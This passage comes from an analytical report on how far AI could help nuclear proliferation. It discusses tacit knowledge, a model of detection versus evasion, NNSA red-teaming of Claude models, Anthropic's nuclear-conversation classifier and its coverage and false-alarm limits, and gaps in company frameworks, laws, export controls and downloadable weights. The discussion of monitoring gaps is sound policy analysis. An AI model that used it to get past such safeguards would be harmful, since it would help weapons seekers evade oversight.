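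*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, adds two cases. Livermore's first two test devices failed, although its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Pakistan reportedly received a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs from China in 1982, but these seem to have done little to speed up its programme.

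Some of these cases are weaker than they look. The Soviet Union also had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war. If producing the plutonium took four years, the first bomb would have taken at least that long, however quickly the designers worked. The Pakistani case rests on news reports. If those reports are right, a lack of material for a first bomb does not explain Pakistan's slow progress.

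The evidence for the Livermore failures doesn't depend on news reports, and the laboratory did not lack material or documents. But its designers deliberately tried something very different from the weapons at Los Alamos. Their failure is better evidence that novelty without experience is dangerous than that copying is difficult. An inexperienced team that used AI to find an original design would face the same danger.

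### How far the two bodies of evidence conflict

The two sides agree on more than popular accounts suggest. Frank himself told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that passing on "knowledge and understanding is much more difficult". Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, as they say South Africa did to some extent.

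Both sides can therefore accept that a capable team could design a crude weapon on paper, and that building it would take further steps. They differ over how long and difficult those steps are, which the experiment could not show because nobody took them. Dennis takes a sensible middle position, calling the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. He thinks a programme without it will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to be stopped altogether.

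Both views suggest that a language model would give only modest help, but for different reasons. If the popular reading of the experiment is right, capable physicists could already work out a simple design in the 1960s, so a model has little to add. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, a newcomer mainly lacks knowledge that nobody has written down, which a model can't have learned from text.

The exception is judgement that experts could explain but never have. An AI that could work out this judgement by reasoning, or by running many simulations, would supply something missing in both accounts. It would be most useful for advanced warheads, where experience matters most. Dennis reports that the US laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the country had only about 50 such people even at the height of the Cold War.

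### Early arsenals and small computers

The designers of the first weapons used desk calculators and punched-card machines, which had very little computing power by modern standards. According to Dennis, simulation codes became essential to improving the US arsenal only as the Cold War went on. Even Los Alamos's computers in 1990, near the end of US testing, were slower than an ordinary laptop today.

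A shortage of computing power is therefore unlikely to have kept any state from building a simple first weapon in recent decades. If a calculation takes an hour on a cheap computer, a surrogate model that is a thousand times faster takes 3.6 seconds, which is convenient but makes no noticeable difference to a nine-year programme.

But early weapons programmes had other advantages. The United States could employ thousands of people and carry out test explosions in the open. A state working in secret has to keep its team small and avoid explosions, so good simulations could help it more than they would have helped the Manhattan Project. Allison and Herzog expect modelling software to help such states avoid the tests that would give them away. But those states would also have no test results of their own to check the simulations against. Dennis cites research showing that 10 to 30 per cent of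 US nuclear tests served to check the codes rather than a particular weapon.

Designing a light, reliable missile warhead takes more calculation than designing a crude bomb, and so does changing an old warhead without testing it. AI's benefits for simulation therefore go mainly to states that already have nuclear weapons, or to new nuclear powers that want better ones.

### The race between hiding and finding

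Allison and Herzog describe a race between technologies that help a state build nuclear weapons unnoticed and technologies that help others detect the effort. The first group includes AI, 3D printing and simulation software. The second includes satellites, environmental sensors and AI that searches images or trade records for suspicious patterns.

They give each side a score and subtract one from the other:

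*relative advantage = ability to evade detection − ability to detect*

The score for evading detection starts at 20, and the score for detection starts at 50. Evasion improves smoothly, quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches 120. It has this ceiling because even excellent AI cannot remove the physical limits on producing material. Detection improves in sudden steps because governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis. For example, the IAEA's powers grew after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

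Allison and Herzog test three rates of AI progress. Their table of results gives the chance that at least one secret attempt to build a weapon escapes detection within ten years:

| Initial doubling time for the ability to evade detection | Usual detection upgrades | Large, early upgrades | Usual upgrades, and more states are tempted | Large upgrades, and more states are tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
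| 36 months | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection nearly removes the risk when AI progress is slow, but does little when it is very fast. In the fastest case, Allison and Herzog expect that controlling the technology and reducing states' reasons to want a weapon would help more.

These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. The model starts with one attempt every 20 years on average, or 0.05 a year. In the slowest case, the ability to evade detection overtakes detection after about 6.3 years, which leaves 3.7 years of the decade. Once it is clearly ahead, about 90 per cent of attempts go unnoticed. The expected number of undetected attempts is therefore roughly

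*0.05 × 3.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.17*

which gives a 16 per cent chance of at least one. Even if evasion had a clear lead for the whole decade, the same assumptions would give only 36 per cent. The jump to 76 per cent comes from a further assumption, that easier hiding would tempt states to make up to four times as many attempts.

Allison and Herzog base the starting rate on a judgement that each of the ten or so capable states has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a secret programme each year. They compare the result with the secret programmes that came to light after 1991, but that record excludes any that remain undiscovered. They present the model as a way to organise the argument, not as a forecast, and deliberately leave out alliances, regional rivalries and domestic politics.

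The model also can't show that faster design would help a state hide its weapons programme, because it combines design, manufacturing and concealment in a single score. A smaller design team would be somewhat less likely to attract attention, but design is already one of the least visible parts of a programme. The state would still have to hide the plant that makes its fissile material, and even an undetected programme can fail to produce a working weapon.

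### Ability and intent

The three kinds of actor face different obstacles:

| Actor | Main obstacles | What faster design would change |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state group | Fissile material, specialists, a safe place to work | Very little, unless the group had already obtained material |
| State seeking a first weapon | Fissile material, secrecy, practical experience | Little if material takes longer than design; possibly years if it doesn't |
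| Nuclear-armed state | Confidence in new designs without tests, production capacity | A great deal of labour, but not its status as a nuclear power |

Theft is the most plausible way for a non-state group to get the material. Bajema and Zarka think AI could help such groups with reconnaissance, including finding weak points in physical security. If so, guarding the material matters more than any design information a chatbot might provide. Robert Selden, one of the Nth Country physicists, later said that a terrorist group could build a weapon, but only if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

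Allison and Herzog use three terms from the political scientist Vipin Narang to describe how a government might seek its first nuclear weapon. It may hedge by building up civilian nuclear technology and putting off the decision to build a bomb, hide a secret programme, or sprint openly for a bomb. A hiding state gains little from faster design while it is still years from having the fissile material. A hedging state could gain more, because its leaders could wait longer before committing themselves. Either would also have to bring AI specialists and nuclear engineers together, and Bajema and Zarka note that bureaucracy can slow or even derail such projects.

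A nuclear-armed state can use AI in all the ways that the US laboratories are trying, and it has the test records to check the results. It may also use AI to keep knowledge it would otherwise lose. MacKenzie and Spinardi warned that even a test ban could erode designers' skills, and Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one thing that would make disarmament hard to reverse. An AI assistant that preserved earlier designers' reasoning would help a laboratory maintain its warheads but also make disarmament easier to undo.

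The survey's conflicting statements about who gains most are easier to reconcile if we separate how much work is saved from how much the outcome changes. Nuclear-armed states probably save the most work. The outcome would change most if a state that has the material for a weapon, but no weapon, became a nuclear power sooner than it otherwise could.

Such a state would first have to want a weapon. In 1963, President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today, although many more countries have the scientists and industry to try. The number has stayed low partly because of treaties, alliances and the fear of discovery, and partly because many governments see no use for a bomb. This is why Bajema and Zarka call intent "the linchpin".

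Both ability and intent affect the risk:

*chance of a new weapon = chance of trying × chance of success if it tries*

If a state has a 2 per cent chance of trying to build a bomb and a 25 per cent chance of succeeding if it tries, its overall chance of getting one is 0.5 per cent. AI that doubled the chance of success would raise the overall chance to 1 per cent. A security guarantee that halved the chance of trying would bring it back to 0.5 per cent.

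AI could also affect intent. Allison and Herzog argue that leaders who once thought a bomb too difficult might come to see it as feasible, or might fear that a rival had reached that conclusion. In the example, if the chance of trying also doubled, the overall chance would rise to 2 per cent. Leaders could react this way even if they overestimated what AI could do.

### How AI could matter more

The case for a small effect depends mainly on fissile material remaining hard to obtain despite AI. Several experts whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed were not sure that it would. Commercial enrichment has become cheaper and easier to hide, and a weapons programme needs far less capacity than a nuclear power industry. The experts feared that AI could help a state master existing enrichment methods or discover new ones. This is a concern rather than a finding, and someone would still have to build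 and run the plant. But if the experts are right, AI could contribute a lot to the spread of nuclear weapons even if it does little for their design.

Tacit knowledge may also be less permanent than it seems. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. Each laboratory once relied on a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but can now buy a machine for the job. AI and robots might similarly turn some engineering and manufacturing skills into standard products.

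One objection is that companies developed PCR machines because thousands of laboratories wanted them, whereas few customers want specialised weapons skills. Allison and Herzog reply that general AI models don't need such customers, because developers train them to be good at all of science and engineering, and some of that ability is useful for weapons. Their worst case, written in 2025, is that the leading systems could rival entire weapons design teams within a few years. Such a model would still lack secret measurements, but it could supply much of the ordinary expertise that a small programme struggles to recruit.

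AI might also make a large difference without removing any single obstacle. Suppose a programme has to overcome six separate problems and has a 70 per cent chance with each. Its chance of solving them all is

*0.7⁶ ≈ 12 per cent*

If AI raises each chance to 80 per cent, the overall chance rises to 26 per cent, more than double what it was. The gain would be smaller if AI helped with only one or two of the problems, or barely helped with the hardest. Help with design calculations alone would probably not have this effect, but a general model might also help with procurement, engineering and planning.

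The most serious concern may be that AI could leave other governments less time to respond. Dennis values the slowness of trial and error because it gives them time to notice a programme and respond with diplomacy or sanctions. Suppose a state has enough material and needs four years to turn it into a weapon. If AI cut that to two, other governments would have half as long to act, during the stage of the programme they find hardest to detect.

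## What do tests of public AI models show, and what keeps the models from helping?

Tests of public AI models have produced very little published evidence about nuclear weapon design. NNSA has tested Anthropic's models since 2024, but its findings are secret. Companies have published their policies on nuclear risk and a few figures for a program that flags suspicious nuclear conversations. They have published much more about biological weapons.

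Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon may run into the developer's safeguards, AI laws, export controls and secrecy law. All of these have gaps, which are widest for models that people can download and run themselves.

### How developers test a model

The simplest test is a set of questions with known answers, which a computer can mark. Red teaming takes more effort, because experts try to get dangerous help from the model and judge its answers. In an uplift trial, one group works on a task with the model while another has only ordinary tools such as a search engine. The difference between their results is an estimate of uplift, the ability that AI adds.

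Testers often use a version of the model without its safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could have done. An ordinary user may therefore get less from the model than the testers did.

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, when they release the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes in detail the company's tests for chemical and biological risk. Experts scored the model's help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant it offered insights that few specialists could.

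The biology experts gave a median score of 2. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but another gave it 0. With panels this small, the choice of experts can affect the result as much as the choice of model.

The testers also found errors of scale, and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them into later work. Chiang and He saw the same problem in their furnace simulation, so it is reasonable to expect it in nuclear work too.

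### Why the hardest questions need cleared experts

A tester has to know the right answer to mark a model's response. Textbooks have the answers for reactor physics, but the details of a weapon are usually Restricted Data, which a company's staff can't normally see. The questions may be sensitive too, because they can reveal what weapon designers consider important.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5, from February 2025, includes scores on nuclear questions. OpenAI had used only unclassified information, so the questions tested skills related to weapons work and did not directly measure weapons development. OpenAI concluded that the model could not meaningfully help to develop a nuclear weapon, but added that a full assessment would require the Energy Department's involvement.

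Publishing the results of a classified test is also risky. If officials announced that a model had answered a design question correctly, anyone with access to the model could ask it something similar and trust the reply. A list of the model's wrong answers would also help them by showing which ideas to discard.

NNSA therefore tells even the developer very little. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 says the company does not publish NNSA's results and receives only high-level measures and guidance from the agency. Anthropic can act on a warning without knowing exactly which answer caused it.

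### What NNSA's tests have shown

NNSA began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to check whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The work took place in a top-secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for one of the most advanced models. The pilot programme also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

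Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has said publicly how often the models gave dangerous help, or whether any answer would have saved a weapons programme time. After a year of testing, they started to develop safeguards together. NNSA may have found something worrying, or it may have wanted protection in place before a later model became dangerous.

The results would also be out of date. The two models named in 2024 came out before AI agents could reliably run and correct simulation code, which now seems to be the most useful thing a general model can do for design. Anthropic was still working with NNSA on evaluations in August 2025, but it has not published a list of the models tested since.

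These tests mainly concern what an outsider could get from a public model. They do not measure what a weapons laboratory could achieve by connecting the same model to secret data and its own codes.

### The nuclear classifier

The most concrete public result of the partnership is a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), it is meant to distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets. Anthropic built it from NNSA's list of warning signs.

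Anthropic could not give NNSA its users' private conversations for testing, so it generated artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the conversations correctly, and Anthropic used the agency's comments to improve it over several rounds.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning conversations and raised no false alarms. Anthropic gives its overall accuracy as 96.2 per cent. Since all the errors were misses, these figures also reveal roughly how many of the test conversations were concerning:

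*share concerning = overall error ÷ miss rate = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%*

If there were 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that raises no false alarms in 80 harmless conversations could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The rate could be higher if real conversations are harder to judge than artificial ones.

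This matters because almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has a harmless reason. Suppose a company handles a million nuclear conversations, of which 100 are concerning, and its classifier catches 95 of those:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flagged conversations that are concerning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 0.3% |

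The classifier raised false alarms in real use. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic gives this as an example of why it combines safeguards. It has not published the number of false alarms.

The classifier also caught the deliberately suspicious conversations of Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running. This is better evidence than a test on artificial examples, but it doesn't show how the classifier performs against a determined outsider.

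In August 2025, the classifier was experimental and monitored an unstated percentage of Claude's traffic. If it monitored half, it could have caught at most about 47 per cent of all concerning conversations, even at the detection rate from the test. Anthropic described the classifier as a way to find misuse, whereas the company's biology safeguards can also block a request.

### Can outsiders judge whether it works?

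Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued in Wired in October 2025 that a reassuring test result might show only that the model had never seen sensitive nuclear data, not that the test was thorough. She thought a classifier based on such an inconclusive result would be a poor safeguard.

Anthropic replied that much of its safety work prepares for future risks, and that the classifier is an example. This is a fair response to the claim that today's models have too little knowledge to be dangerous, since a safeguard is easier to install before it is needed. It doesn't address the complaint that outsiders can't tell whether the classifier works.

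NNSA's involvement provides some independent scrutiny. Its experts have access to classified weapons information and no product to sell, and they checked the labels themselves. But the agency also wants AI companies as partners in its own weapons work, so it isn't fully independent. It has published no assessment of how the classifier performs on real traffic.

Anthropic and NNSA could publish some of the missing information without revealing anything about weapons. Anthropic could report the share of traffic it monitors, the number of conversations flagged and the number that staff confirmed as misuse. NNSA could say whether its experts have tested the current model. The warning signs would have to stay secret, because a list of them would help people avoid detection.

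Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers. Anthropic now lists the development of the classifier among its past projects with the Energy Department.

### Do companies treat nuclear risk as a separate danger?

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they watch for and the safeguards they will use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat nuclear risk differently in theirs.

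In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A threshold for helping states is unusual, since most companies' policies of this kind focus on individuals and small groups. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced it with thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only.

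In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic gave no reason for removing nuclear and radiological risks from the policy. They suggest that Anthropic may now consider these risks unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. That would fit the view that fissile material is the main obstacle to building a weapon. The argument would be weaker for a state that already has the material, and the old threshold could have covered such a state.

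However, Anthropic lists radiological and nuclear threats among the risks covered by its second framework, which is for meeting the company's legal obligations.

Anthropic's system cards show a similar change. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on chemical and biological weapons, autonomy and cybersecurity, but its contents list has none on nuclear weapons. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise described safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The company may still test for nuclear risk without reporting it.

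OpenAI made a similar move earlier. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, put nuclear weapons in the same closely monitored category as chemical and biological weapons. The April 2025 version kept biological and chemical risks in that category but moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. Unlike the monitored categories, this list has no thresholds at which models must meet set safeguards.

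Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 kept all four kinds of weapon under a single threshold. The threshold applies when a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe additional harm. Grouping the weapons can hide differences between them, because a model may be much more useful for biology than for nuclear design. The focus on people with modest resources also leaves out established weapons laboratories.

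In these versions, none of the three frameworks treats nuclear weapons as a separate, fully monitored danger. The companies have some reason for this, because they need a government to test the most sensitive nuclear knowledge, whereas they can test biological knowledge with outside scientists and publish the scores.

The frameworks' commitments are also generally weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 revision and measure written commitments, not how well the safeguards worked.

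### A threshold that could cover weapons laboratories

Anthropic's policy has another threshold that could apply to nuclear design. It covers models that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic names weapons development as one such field. The danger here is that a model could help people who are already experts.

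For now, however, Anthropic measures only AI research. It considers a model to have reached the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The company argues that AI research suits the models' present strengths and is easier to measure than other fields. It hopes to develop measures for the other fields later.

AI research is a reasonable early warning because a model can run and check many of its own experiments in that field. Nuclear design depends more on secret data and physical experiments, so AI will probably speed it up later and by less. But a measure of AI research can't show when a weapons laboratory has reached the point that Anthropic is worried about.

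The measurement is also disputed. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, partly because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its own research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's same judgement about the next model, citing an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3.

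### What the AI laws require

Company frameworks began as voluntary policies, but lawmakers have since built on them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incidents it covers include a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

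SB 53 therefore prevents a large developer from ignoring nuclear risk altogether, but it doesn't specify how to test for that risk or how much is acceptable. Developers can also redact what they publish to protect national security, so the law can't force them to publish NNSA's findings.

Two exceptions in SB 53 matter for nuclear weapons. The law doesn't count information that is already publicly available in a similar form, such as most basic physics. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it doesn't restrict the use of AI at Los Alamos or the other weapons laboratories.

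The definition also fits slow proliferation poorly. Suppose an AI model helps a state finish a weapon design two years early, and the state never uses the weapon. The balance of power may have changed, but no incident has caused 50 casualties. A prosecutor would have to argue that the developer could foresee an eventual attack.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers help with nuclear weapons and, as amended, closely follows California's law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer might not recognise a nuclear incident that quickly, because deciding whether an answer was dangerous may require someone with a security clearance.

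The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one of four categories that developers of the most powerful models must always assess. The code covers designing and developing weapons as well as using them, and it includes lowering barriers for newcomers and increasing the harm an attacker could cause. That wording could cover some of the help AI gives to experts.

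Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. European officials can ask an American company how it assessed nuclear risk, but US secrecy law may prevent the company from showing them the most important evidence.

### Secrecy law and export controls

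AI laws are recent, while controls on nuclear information and equipment date from the 1940s. Secrecy law discourages American companies from training public models on Restricted Data, but it has little power over developers abroad, and no court has decided whether it covers answers that a model generates.

The United States also restricts exports of some simulation codes, computers and technical help. These rules apply to codes for civilian reactors as well as weapons. They probably contributed to the public models' poor results at Oak Ridge, although that was not their purpose.

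But much simulation software is open to everyone, including general programs for heat, stress and fluid flow. An AI agent can also write a new program from published equations. Controls on existing codes don't prevent this, although the user then has to find a way to check the result.

Export controls on computer hardware have a mixed record. The United States put the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, on a trade blacklist in 1997. In January 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that the academy had still obtained American-designed chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years. Many were commercial products that anyone could buy from a reseller.

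In October 2022, the United States imposed wider limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, partly over concerns about weapons of mass destruction, and it has revised them several times since. Such limits can raise the cost of training a large model or running many detailed simulations. They do much less to prevent a crude first design, which needs little computing power. Renting computing time in another country has also been a way around the limits, because no chip crosses a border.

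Governments can also apply export controls to an AI model itself. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page by the software vendor Bike4Mind. Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The case isn't known to have involved nuclear risk, but it shows that a government can quickly cut off a model that runs on its developer's computers.

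### Models that anyone can download

Such an order has no effect on copies of a model's weights that people already hold. They can run the model offline and alter it, so the developer has to rely mostly on the precautions it took before release.

Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data as a precaution. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, the downloadable models it released in August 2025, using filters it had developed for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. OpenAI also tested how dangerous altered versions of the models could become in biology and cybersecurity, but not in nuclear weapons.

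Filters have less to remove on nuclear weapons because secrecy has already kept most design details out of public text. The remaining material is largely ordinary physics and engineering, which a model needs for reactor safety, medicine and many other uses. Filters also can't easily remove general skills such as writing simulation code, which may help a capable weapons programme more than any single document.

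A downloaded model also lets a state keep its questions private, connect the model to its own codes and train it on its own records. Los Alamos obtained the same advantages by persuading OpenAI to deliver a model's weights to a secure site. A country without such a partner can get some of these advantages for free, though with a less capable model and without American test data.

A small group gains less because it has few codes or records to connect to a model. It also needs computers that can run a large model. For this group, a company's safeguards may be less of an obstacle than the model's unreliability on secret subjects.

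Laws can apply to some of these models before release. SB 53 covers large developers whether or not they publish their weights, and the EU code also covers the most powerful downloadable models. But a state can do little to enforce its law against a foreign company that does no business there, and people can use a downloaded copy without dealing with the developer.
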